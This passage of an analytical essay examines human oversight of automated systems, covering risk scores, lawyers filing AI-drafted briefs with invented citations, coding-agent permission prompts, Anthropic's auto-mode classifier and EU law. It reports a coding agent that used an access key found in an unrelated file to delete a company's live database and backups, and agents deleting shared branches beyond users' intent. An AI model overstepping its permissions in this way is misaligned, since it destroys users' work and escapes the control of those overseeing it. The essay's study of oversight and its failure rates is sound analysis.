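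Green's second finding is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable and protect the agencies and companies responsible for them. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it can't change a sentence, and that if it can, it needs to be reliable, which a judge's discretion doesn't ensure.

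Green's clearest example of blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the police officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The case comes close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, except that the officers had some control. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such an unreliable system.

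Green would still let agencies use algorithms with human review for important decisions, but they would first have to justify both the algorithm and the planned oversight in writing. They would also test whether people can catch the algorithm's errors, ideally first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be banned however well the oversight worked.

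### Testing the proposal on Allegheny

The evidence from Allegheny partly conflicts with Green's first finding. Green acknowledges De-Arteaga and colleagues' results only briefly and cites another study against them. The Allegheny results suggest that officials can catch some errors if they have the right information and enough freedom, so Green's "unable" is too strong. Still, staff investigated 57 per cent of the wrongly labelled families, and nobody has shown that they could spot errors in the model itself.

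His second finding is better supported. In 2019 the county claimed that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. The study that supports part of this claim wasn't published until a year later. But De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county for being open about the fault, and there is no sign that it blamed the hotline staff. An agency won't necessarily pass on the blame just because a policy lets it.

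Green also argues that even if officials corrected every inaccurate score, their success would make it harder to object to a tool that was unjust for other reasons. In Allegheny, staff who catch calculation errors may make the tool look safer without making removal a better measure of danger. If the tool's target is sound, however, effective oversight is a good reason to trust the tool more.

The county might have passed much of Green's test, since it says it consulted the community, validated the tool and had an ethical review before the launch. It doesn't mention testing whether staff could recognise a wrong score. Poland's ministry would have done far worse. It tried out the questionnaire in 24 job centres, but used the results to refine the questions and meet its quotas. The scheme might never have started if the ministry had been required to justify those quotas in public. But a ministry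 that kept its formula secret could also have written a misleading justification, so reviewers would need to see the formula themselves.

De-Arteaga and colleagues, who wrote before Green, respond differently to the weaknesses of oversight. They warn against full automation and want designers to make it easier for staff to recognise and correct mistakes. A later article, *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, recommends keeping human oversight but requiring continuous and rigorous checks on whether it works. Green also wants monitoring after an agency adopts a tool, so the practical disagreement is small.

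Testing before launch isn't enough. A laboratory test with correct data, for example, would never have revealed the Allegheny fault. An agency could recalculate a sample of scores every month and check whether staff had rejected the incorrect ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues made a similar check, but only after staff had been seeing the faulty scores for months.

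## Lawyers who sign court filings drafted with AI

A lawyer who files a brief drafted by AI has more control over it than a doctor has over a diagnostic tool or a clerk over a risk score. She can look up every case it cites, rewrite any sentence or refuse to file it. She also usually chose the tool. The argument for holding the signer responsible is therefore strongest for court filings.

### What the signature certifies

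Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion in a US federal civil case. According to Florida Justice's summary, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the filing has no improper purpose and its legal contentions are warranted. Under Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, a similar state rule, a contention is warranted if existing law supports it or the lawyer has a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. A lawyer can lose without breaking the rule, as long as she looked into the law first.

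The 2012 text in Justia's *Rule 11* already required lawyers to sign court filings, ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the requirement wasn't created to make AI products acceptable. A lawyer who signs an AI's draft makes the same promise as one who signs a trainee's. But lawyers often sign without thinking about what the signature means, according to Richmond (2025) in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*.

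### From Mata to Sullivan & Cromwell

In 2022 a passenger sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched the reply with ChatGPT, which hallucinated, or invented, several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the reply.

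In *Mata v. Avianca*, LoDuca had read the document for "flow" and grammar. Judge Kevin Castel found that he had not read any of the cases it cited, and that nothing suggested he had asked Schwartz about contrary precedent. Schwartz looked up one of the cases, couldn't find it, and relied on it anyway because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case, which is a clear example of automation bias.

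Avianca's lawyers soon reported that they couldn't find the cases, but Schwartz and LoDuca didn't begin to tell the truth for another ten weeks. They submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Much of the punishment was for the cover-up. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had told the truth early.

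The English High Court dealt with two similar cases in June 2025. In one, a claim against a London council over temporary housing, the claimant's lawyers had cited five fictitious cases. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that an earlier judge couldn't establish that AI was the source, but still referred the lawyers to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, just as they would check a trainee's work. The court brought no contempt proceedings, but warned that a public reprimand alone would rarely be enough in future.

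Some penalties have since become much heavier. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer cited another invented case in his answer to the court's complaint, and another after that. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The client lost the lawsuit because of its lawyer's conduct, though it had presumably never seen the drafts.

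Large firms make these mistakes too. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained AI hallucinations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reported that the motion also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code and that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the errors. The press reports from that month mention no fine.

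### A check that takes minutes

Anyone can find out quickly whether a court decision exists. Schwartz admitted that he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. In March 2026 a federal appeals court said that checking citations had become easier than ever, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026).

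Citations are easy to check, which also helps a court decide whom to blame. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes a ruling against a New York lawyer who said she checked citations by hand. The judge called this obviously false, because a manual check would have "instantly shown" that the citations were fake, and fined her $2,500. An invented case in a signed brief is therefore better evidence that the signer didn't look than a missed tumour is, since even careful radiologists miss some. Htin's worry that courts will infer carelessness from an accident applies much less to court filings.

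The check has to be independent of the system that made the error. In the trademark case, the lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports on a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had caught invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Schwartz could say in 2023 that the technology was new, but the judge in this case wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a course.

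A quick citation search catches only the crudest errors, such as invented cases. If a brief cites 60 cases and each search takes two minutes, the lawyer needs two hours to confirm that they all exist. Reading them at 20 minutes each would take 20 hours. She still has to read them, because a real case cited for something it doesn't support will pass a citation search, as Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases, of which 53 per cent were invented citations, 26 per cent misrepresented real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations.

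Twenty hours is still a reasonable demand. Even before AI, lawyers had to read the cases they cited, and one who doesn't have time to read 60 can cite 15. Holding the signer responsible is fair if she can practically test the output against an independent source. Annie's reviewer could do that for a single summary, if the hospital letter was open beside it. The doctor who suspects that a flagged nodule is a harmless cyst can't, because she won't know without a biopsy.

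### The case that the AI left out

Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks an AI for a brief. The brief cites 12 cases, all real and accurately described, but omits a recent appeal decision that would have won the case. Checking the 12 cases won't reveal the omission. The lawyer can correct errors in the cases cited, but she has much less control over which cases the AI selects. To find the missing decision, she would have to research the question herself, which is the work the tool was supposed to save her.

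Rules about citations mostly don't cover relevant cases that an AI leaves out. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new court rule under which filings must verify that the authorities "identified exist and are accurately cited". A brief could comply while omitting the most important case in the field. English solicitors must draw the court's attention to relevant cases likely to affect the outcome, but only to those "of which the lawyer is aware". A solicitor who leaves the search to an AI may be aware of fewer cases and so have fewer to disclose.

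Broader duties cover part of this gap. English solicitors must provide a competent service, and Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, so asking a chatbot one question may not be enough. Castel evidently thought LoDuca should have asked about contrary precedent. But showing that a competent lawyer would have found a particular case takes an argument about how lawyers do research, while a court can confirm in seconds that a case doesn't exist.

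Opposing lawyers provide a safeguard that patients and benefit claimants don't have, but only against some omissions. Suppose a tenant's lawyer files a brief drafted with AI. The landlord's lawyer has every reason to cite a decision the AI left out if it hurts the tenant, but may not mention one that would help the tenant. Unless the judge knows of that decision, the tenant loses and probably never finds out why, and nobody fines the tenant's lawyer.

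Lawyers missed cases before AI too, and a good tool may miss fewer than a tired associate. But someone who did the search herself knows roughly where she didn't look. A lawyer with an AI's draft can recover some of that knowledge by searching a legal database for later decisions that cite the ones she has, or by asking a second tool for the best argument against her client. She can also notice that the cases come from the wrong jurisdiction. A speaker quoted by the ABA Journal warned that tools may offer federal law where state law applies, or cases that count in San Antonio but not in El Paso. Because she wrote the question, she can also reframe it, which Poland's clerks could not do. Whether she takes these steps depends on whether she suspects that something is missing, and a fluent draft with 12 good citations gives her little reason to.

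### Who answers inside a firm

One lawyer often signs what another has drafted and a third has reviewed. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes how this went wrong at a firm of about 440 lawyers in Illinois. A partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to write part of a brief, relying on other partners to review it. They did, but lead counsel didn't regard checking the cases as part of his final review and apparently relied on her for that. The firm had once required permission to use AI in a brief, but by then it only told lawyers to review the output "meticulously". Lead counsel said that just one of the 58 cited cases was false, but the other side found fourteen that didn't support what the brief said about them.

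In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000. That seems about right, since the partner could have looked up the case in two minutes, but the firm had designed a review in which nobody was responsible for checking citations. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell's AI policy and second review both failed. Extra signatures can make each signer less careful if everyone assumes someone else has read the cases.

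A lawyer's signature doesn't relieve the organisation of responsibility, so within a firm responsibility shifts only in the weak sense. Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, which is why LoDuca's firm had to share the fine. In *Ayinde*, Sharp told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures and warned that courts would ask whether they had.

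The signer can't delegate the duty to someone else, either. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York lawyer who let others use his login to file papers he hadn't written or reviewed. One paper still contained an AI tool's offer of a "more coherent version of the text". The court treated his duties under Rule 11 as nondelegable and referred him to a disciplinary committee. In Colorado, a lawyer who falsely blamed an intern for his AI errors was suspended for a year and a day and served 90 days, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

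An associate who has to use the firm's AI tool and finish a brief by midnight is in a weaker position than the partner who signs it. She didn't choose the tool and may not be able to refuse, so most of the responsibility should stay with the partner and the firm, provided she didn't hide how she wrote the brief.

### The companies that sell the tools

None of the court orders described here makes an AI company pay anything. The orders are weak evidence about whether the company was at fault, because Rule 11 applies to lawyers, firms and parties to the lawsuit, and the company is none of these. A fined lawyer could try to sue the company, but she would have to explain why she hadn't checked the output. Her contract would probably also be an obstacle, since software companies commonly disclaim responsibility for accuracy and cap what they owe.

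The companies regard checking as the lawyer's job. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, rightly calls the errors "easily avoidable" if lawyers verify what they file. It also sells CoCounsel, an AI tool that a lawyer admitted using in *Farris*, a case about errors in a brief that reached a federal appeals court in 2026. The court warned that even tools from trusted legal providers carry this risk. A 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library found that leading legal research tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of tests. The tools have presumably improved since. A lawyer who pays for a specialist product has a better excuse for trusting it than someone who uses a free chatbot.

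For invented citations, the company may even be able to prevent the error most cheaply. It could build an automatic search of a case database into the tool once, so that thousands of lawyers wouldn't each have to spend two hours checking every brief. Courts put little pressure on it to do so, because their orders seldom record which tool was at fault. Of the 587 US entries in Charlotin's database that involve lawyers, 466 don't identify the tool, by Vaquill's count. The explanation for the error usually stops at the signer, as it did with Annie. That is fairer here, because the signer could have caught the error, but it doesn't help the next buyer learn which tools to avoid.

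### What the count can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had identified 2,334 cases involving AI-hallucinated material by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He collects decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. By Vaquill's count in October, 885 of the 1,492 US entries concerned people who represented themselves rather than lawyers. These people can check whether a case exists as easily as a lawyer can, but they may not understand what it decided, so it is less fair to expect them to catch subtler errors.

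US entries in the database involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. The heavily publicised fine in *Mata* evidently didn't stop this. But the number of lawyers using AI must have grown too, and nobody knows by how much. Suppose they filed 50,000 AI-assisted documents in 2025. If they filed 200,000 by mid-October 2026, the share that ended up in the database fell from 0.41 to 0.18 per cent. If they filed only 60,000, it rose to 0.60 per cent. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023, but most of those 40 million presumably involved no AI, so the comparison doesn't help establish that share.

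The quarterly count of cases worldwide has recently begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure covers less than eight weeks, and he keeps finding older decisions. His total grew by 150 after 10 October, so at least 33 of the added cases must date from before the fourth quarter. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise a little, though perhaps not enough to reverse the trend.

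Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. He sells a citation checker, so he would have an interest in exaggerating the problem, but he told Robert that there aren't many cases, all things considered. The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's remark that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Opposing lawyers miss even some obvious errors. In the appeal that Greenberg Traurig describes, the court criticised them for failing to notice two invented cases.

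Sanctions may have helped, but the evidence is weak because courts became stricter while the tools improved, and the fall could be due to either. The penalties are also uneven. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a sum of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, though the largest is $110,204.38. The appeals court that criticised the opposing lawyers only reprimanded the lawyer who had cited the invented cases. Better tools also make checking feel less worthwhile. If one citation in 1,000 is fake, a lawyer who checks 60 per brief will find a fake about once in 17 briefs, and may stop checking before then.

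Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help separate the two explanations. Both groups use the improved tools, but only lawyers can lose their licence. If lawyers' errors fell faster, that would suggest sanctions work, although lawyers also have better access to specialist tools. Courts could estimate the error rate by drawing a few hundred briefs at random, asking how the lawyers wrote them and checking every citation, including those nobody challenged. Finding the cases the briefs should have cited would be far more expensive, because somebody would have to redo the research.

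## Users who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps using software tools. A coding agent, for example, can read and change a company's program files and run commands on a programmer's computer. A doctor may approve one AI diagnosis per patient, but a programmer may have to approve a hundred of an agent's actions in a day. However, the programmer wrote the task and can change it whenever she likes, so she has far more control over what the AI is asked to do than a hotline worker who is given a risk score.

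### What a permission prompt asks

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It originally asked for approval by default before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The prompt shows the proposed action, and the user can allow it, refuse it or choose not to see that kind of prompt again.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code, and some exist only on her computer while others are on a server she shares with colleagues. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that responded to this request by trying to delete branches on the server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. An approval prompt would show the programmer the delete command, but little of what she needs to judge it. She would have to notice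 that the command applied to the server, and know whether anyone still needed those branches and whether they could be restored.

Many users authorise far more than one action at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users can't have examined the actions they authorised, because the agent hadn't proposed them yet.

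### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the same August 2026 post. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, which it calls approval fatigue. It also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful user would approve those too.

Suppose Priya and Tom each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands, and each refuses 30. Priya refuses all 10 dangerous commands and 20 harmless ones that would have wasted her time. Tom approves all 10 dangerous commands and refuses 30 harmless ones because he has changed his mind about the task. Both approve 97 per cent of their prompts. That rate would prove carelessness only if more than 3 per cent of the prompts deserved a refusal, and nobody has published the share that do. Timing the clicks, which was revealing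 about Cigna's doctors, wouldn't prove carelessness either, because a programmer can recognise a routine command in a second.

Anthropic's earlier post reported an approval rate of 93 per cent. The rise since then is a little surprising, because rules that skip prompts mostly apply to commands the user would have approved anyway, which should lower the rate among the remaining prompts. Perhaps the agent's proposals improved, or users became less careful. The two figures may also cover different groups of users.

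Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that agents present for a whole task, a much higher rate than for individual commands. Many of these rejections probably reflect a preference for a different design rather than a concern about danger, but they show that users read some of what they are asked to approve. Users are also better placed to question how the agent has framed the task when they review a plan than when they review a single command, because the agent hasn't yet settled on an approach.

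### Planting a dangerous command

A direct way to tell careful users from careless ones is to plant a command known to be dangerous and see who refuses it. The test should also record how often the same people refuse harmless commands, since someone who refused everything would otherwise pass.

Anthropic ran the first part of this test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what.

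Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Ordinary users refuse 3 per cent of prompts, so the testers may have had some ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, though the two groups aren't really comparable. The result is still strong evidence that people miss obvious dangers in these prompts, and it supports Anthropic's interpretation of the 97 per cent approval rate far better than the approval rate itself does.

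The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but the later group may also have included more testers who were careless from the start, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action, and it blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, which suggests that human approval adds very little to a good classifier.

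But the test left out most of what a human reviewer is supposed to contribute. The testers worked on someone else's code, with nothing of their own at risk and no colleagues whose work they might recognise. A programmer at her own company might know that a server with a dull name holds the customer records. The medical tests in which AI beats doctors have a similar weakness.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those that used the classifier. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have offered more opportunities for serious harm. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since people get more use out of an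 agent that can run for hours without interruption.

### Asking less often

Experienced programmers do much of their checking outside the approval prompts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, 12 from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The programmers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing a set of tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on tests saves a lot of reading, but a test finds only the faults it was written to find, so it wouldn't reveal, for example, that the agent had deleted a colleague's branch.

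Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

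Showing users fewer prompts could make each one more useful. Suppose 5 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous. With manual approval, the user has to find one dangerous action in every 200 prompts. A classifier that blocks 89 per cent of dangerous actions and 0.4 per cent of harmless ones, as Anthropic's did in separate tests, would block about eight actions, roughly half of them dangerous. A user asked about only those eight would have good reason to read each prompt. But for every 2,000 actions the agent took, about one dangerous action would go ahead without the user being asked.

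In auto mode, the user chooses the task and perhaps some limits, and a classifier checks whether each action falls within them. This makes it hard to say that the user decided on a particular action. With manual approval, Anthropic could at least point to the user's click, even a careless one. Some users haven't chosen auto mode either, because they never changed the default.

The classifier's mistakes show how uncertain that judgment is. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. O'Neill made the same point about parents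 who had consented to the removal of tissue but not organs.

Auto mode may still be better than manual approval. If the classifier catches six times as many dangerous commands as people do, requiring a click for each action would mainly make users appear to be in control. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier could be worse than manual approval for someone who checks every action carefully. Judging by the planted commands, few people check that carefully for long.

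### One named owner for each agent

BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) cites a survey in which 10 per cent of organisations said they had given AI decision-making powers, and respondents expected this to reach 35 per cent within three years. If nobody approves each action, an employer can instead name one person who answers for everything the agent does. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* recommends this, and adds that this person should be accountable for the agent's behaviour as well as its benefits.

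In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Of the 29 respondents, 21 agreed, 5 disagreed and 3 were neutral, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to escape responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University was among those who disagreed, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents as autonomous might be fine when the stakes were low.

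The article about the panel recommends naming an accountable human for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developer and the company that deploys the agent. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because a company can name someone much more easily than it can distribute responsibility. The two recommendations are compatible in principle, since one person's accountability needn't reduce anyone else's. In practice, an investigation may stop once it has identified the named person, as the explanation of Annie's false diagnosis did.

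Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) show in *From Tool to Agent* what it can be like to answer for a system's decisions. They interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The five in finance used software that approved or refused loans, and had to explain the results to customers. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one of them said. Another had seen two friends in very similar situations apply for loans, and only one was approved. He could only say that he didn't know why and was sorry.

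Some of the finance workers thought the software had missed important circumstances, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster, but they had few ways to record this or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry". The doctors were better off, because they made the final decision themselves. The managers and shift workers were in between. They could depart from the system's recommendation, but a recruiting director said doing so "feels like the decision that needs defending".

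SmarterArticles describes a field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Anne-Sophie Mayer and colleagues, which found that workers had to justify AI decisions they hadn't made. When workers couldn't keep learning from the people they spoke to, the duty to explain the AI's answer tended to become pressure to accept it. The loan officers didn't sign off on anything, yet customers still held them to account, so removing the approval step doesn't necessarily remove the blame. A named owner could easily end up in the same position. The study is small, and each arrangement came mostly from one industry, so it can't show whether the arrangement or the industry caused the workers' problems. The systems also weren't agents asking for permission.

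Agents make responsibility harder to assign because one task may pass through several systems. A paper in the journal *Digital Society*, which SmarterArticles mentions, describes a "responsibility cascade" in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of a workflow. Suppose one agent reads customers' complaints, another decides who qualifies for a refund and a third pays it. If the first agent misreads a date and the company wrongly refuses 400 refunds, the employee in charge of the second agent can say that it applied the rules correctly to the information it received. Naming a single owner for the whole workflow has an advantage here, because that person would at least have to find out where the error began. Responsibility therefore needn't be lost just because a task has many steps.

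Whether the arrangement is fair depends on what the owner can do. Being named as the owner doesn't give someone any of the four conditions for real review, which are knowledge, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. A manager who chose the agent, decided which systems it could reach and can switch it off has more control than someone who approves its actions one at a time. A junior engineer whose name went on a form after the purchase has very little control. Lena Smart, who works with a body that sets standards for AI agents, says in TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* that non-technical decision makers often want to make the technical staff liable. This is only one person's observation, but employers have an obvious reason to shift liability this way.

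Asking who will be responsible for the outcome can also stop a bad project. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. They were usually comfortable using a language model when a human was clearly responsible for the outcome. When they couldn't make the roles clear, teams often gave up on the model, even if they thought it would have improved their work. People who expect to be held responsible for a system have a reason to ask hard questions about it, provided they can still reject it.

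### Who pays when an agent causes harm

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that provides software to car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) recounts that the founder, Jeremy Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. Thirty hours later, Crane was still trying to restore service. Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic the model and Railway the storage, but PocketOS and its customers bore the immediate consequences.

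If one of those customers sued in California, AB 316, a state law in force since 1 January 2026, would prevent any defendant from escaping liability by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. Software Architecture Gathering (2026), a conference programme, describes the law as applying to the deployer, but the statute covers any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI. It could therefore apply to the company that trained the model, the company that built an agent on top of it, the business that used the agent and, at least on paper, the employee who ran it.

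AB 316 doesn't by itself make any of them liable. The customer would still have to prove the rest of the case, such as that somebody was negligent. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. So a developer can still blame the user, though not the machine, and a record that the user approved the harmful command would be useful evidence.

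Auto mode weakens that argument, because the user never clicked to approve the action and the developer's classifier let it through. The developer could still reply that the user should have followed its advice to review high-stakes changes personally. The maker of a diagnostic tool has a similar defence if it warned the doctor about the tool's limits. Courts will probably have to decide how much weight to give such advice when the developer has also made auto mode the default.

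Contracts often favour the developer more than AB 316 does, because they usually cap damages. Suppose a programmer pays $100 a month for an agent under terms that cap damages at a year's fees, and the agent destroys work worth $50,000. If the cap is enforceable, she can recover at most $1,200. A large company may be able to negotiate better terms, and Enterprise AI World advises companies to establish what their suppliers will do if an agent causes harm. An individual subscriber usually has to accept the standard terms or go without. The terms bind only the parties who agreed to them, so they wouldn't normally prevent an injured outsider from suing the developer.

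An employee who owns or supervises an agent has less to fear from such a lawsuit than from being disciplined by the employer. In most legal systems, the employer pays for harm that employees negligently cause at work. Naming an employee as the agent's owner therefore does little to protect the company from outsiders' claims, though it identifies someone the company can discipline.

Some researchers want the law to consider parties other than the user. According to SmarterArticles, a group at Harvard has proposed classifying agents much as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually controls them. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* recommends changes that would let courts hold service providers liable, partly because they are often best able to pay compensation. But the party best able to pay may not be the one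 best able to prevent the harm. A developer can improve a classifier for all its users at once, but it can't easily know which files in a customer's system contain the key to a live database. Businesses would have less reason to keep such keys away from their agents if the developer had to pay for all the harm, and the developer would have less reason to improve the classifier if users had to pay for it all.

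## European rules on human review

The European Union's laws on human review are more general than most of the rules described so far, which apply to one profession or one American state. They cover lenders, employers, public agencies and many others. The oldest is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for the organisations that make and use AI systems, and a new directive on defective products sets out when software makers must pay for an injury.

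### What counts as a "solely" automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

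These rights depend on the word "solely" in Article 22. The article applies if a bank's software refuses a loan and sends the letter itself. If a clerk has to click "confirm" before each letter goes out, the bank can argue that a human took part in the decision. If that argument succeeds, the applicant loses these rights, although nothing about her refusal has changed. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the word as a long-standing concern.

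European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2018 with guidance saying that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and a refused applicant can't tell whether the clerk spent ten minutes or one second on her case. Nobody is likely to blame the clerk. The clerk's approval works against the applicant, much as a medical director's signature helps an insurer claim that a doctor made the decision.

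### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights. It added that it only supplies information to its partners, and that they make the decisions.

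In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union answered a question from a court in Wiesbaden, ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that software at the credit agency SCHUFA produced the score automatically, so the remaining question was whether the score affected people significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played "a determining role" and counted as a decision, even though SCHUFA never refuses anyone a loan.

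The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scores, and the bank generally couldn't because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates them, so each could refer OQ to the other. The court saw this as a way to circumvent Article 22.

The court focused on the credit score, which settled the outcome, rather than on the bank employee's approval. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that human involvement at the banks didn't matter because they followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. OQ didn't have to show that someone had approved her refusal without reading her file, which would have been very hard to prove.

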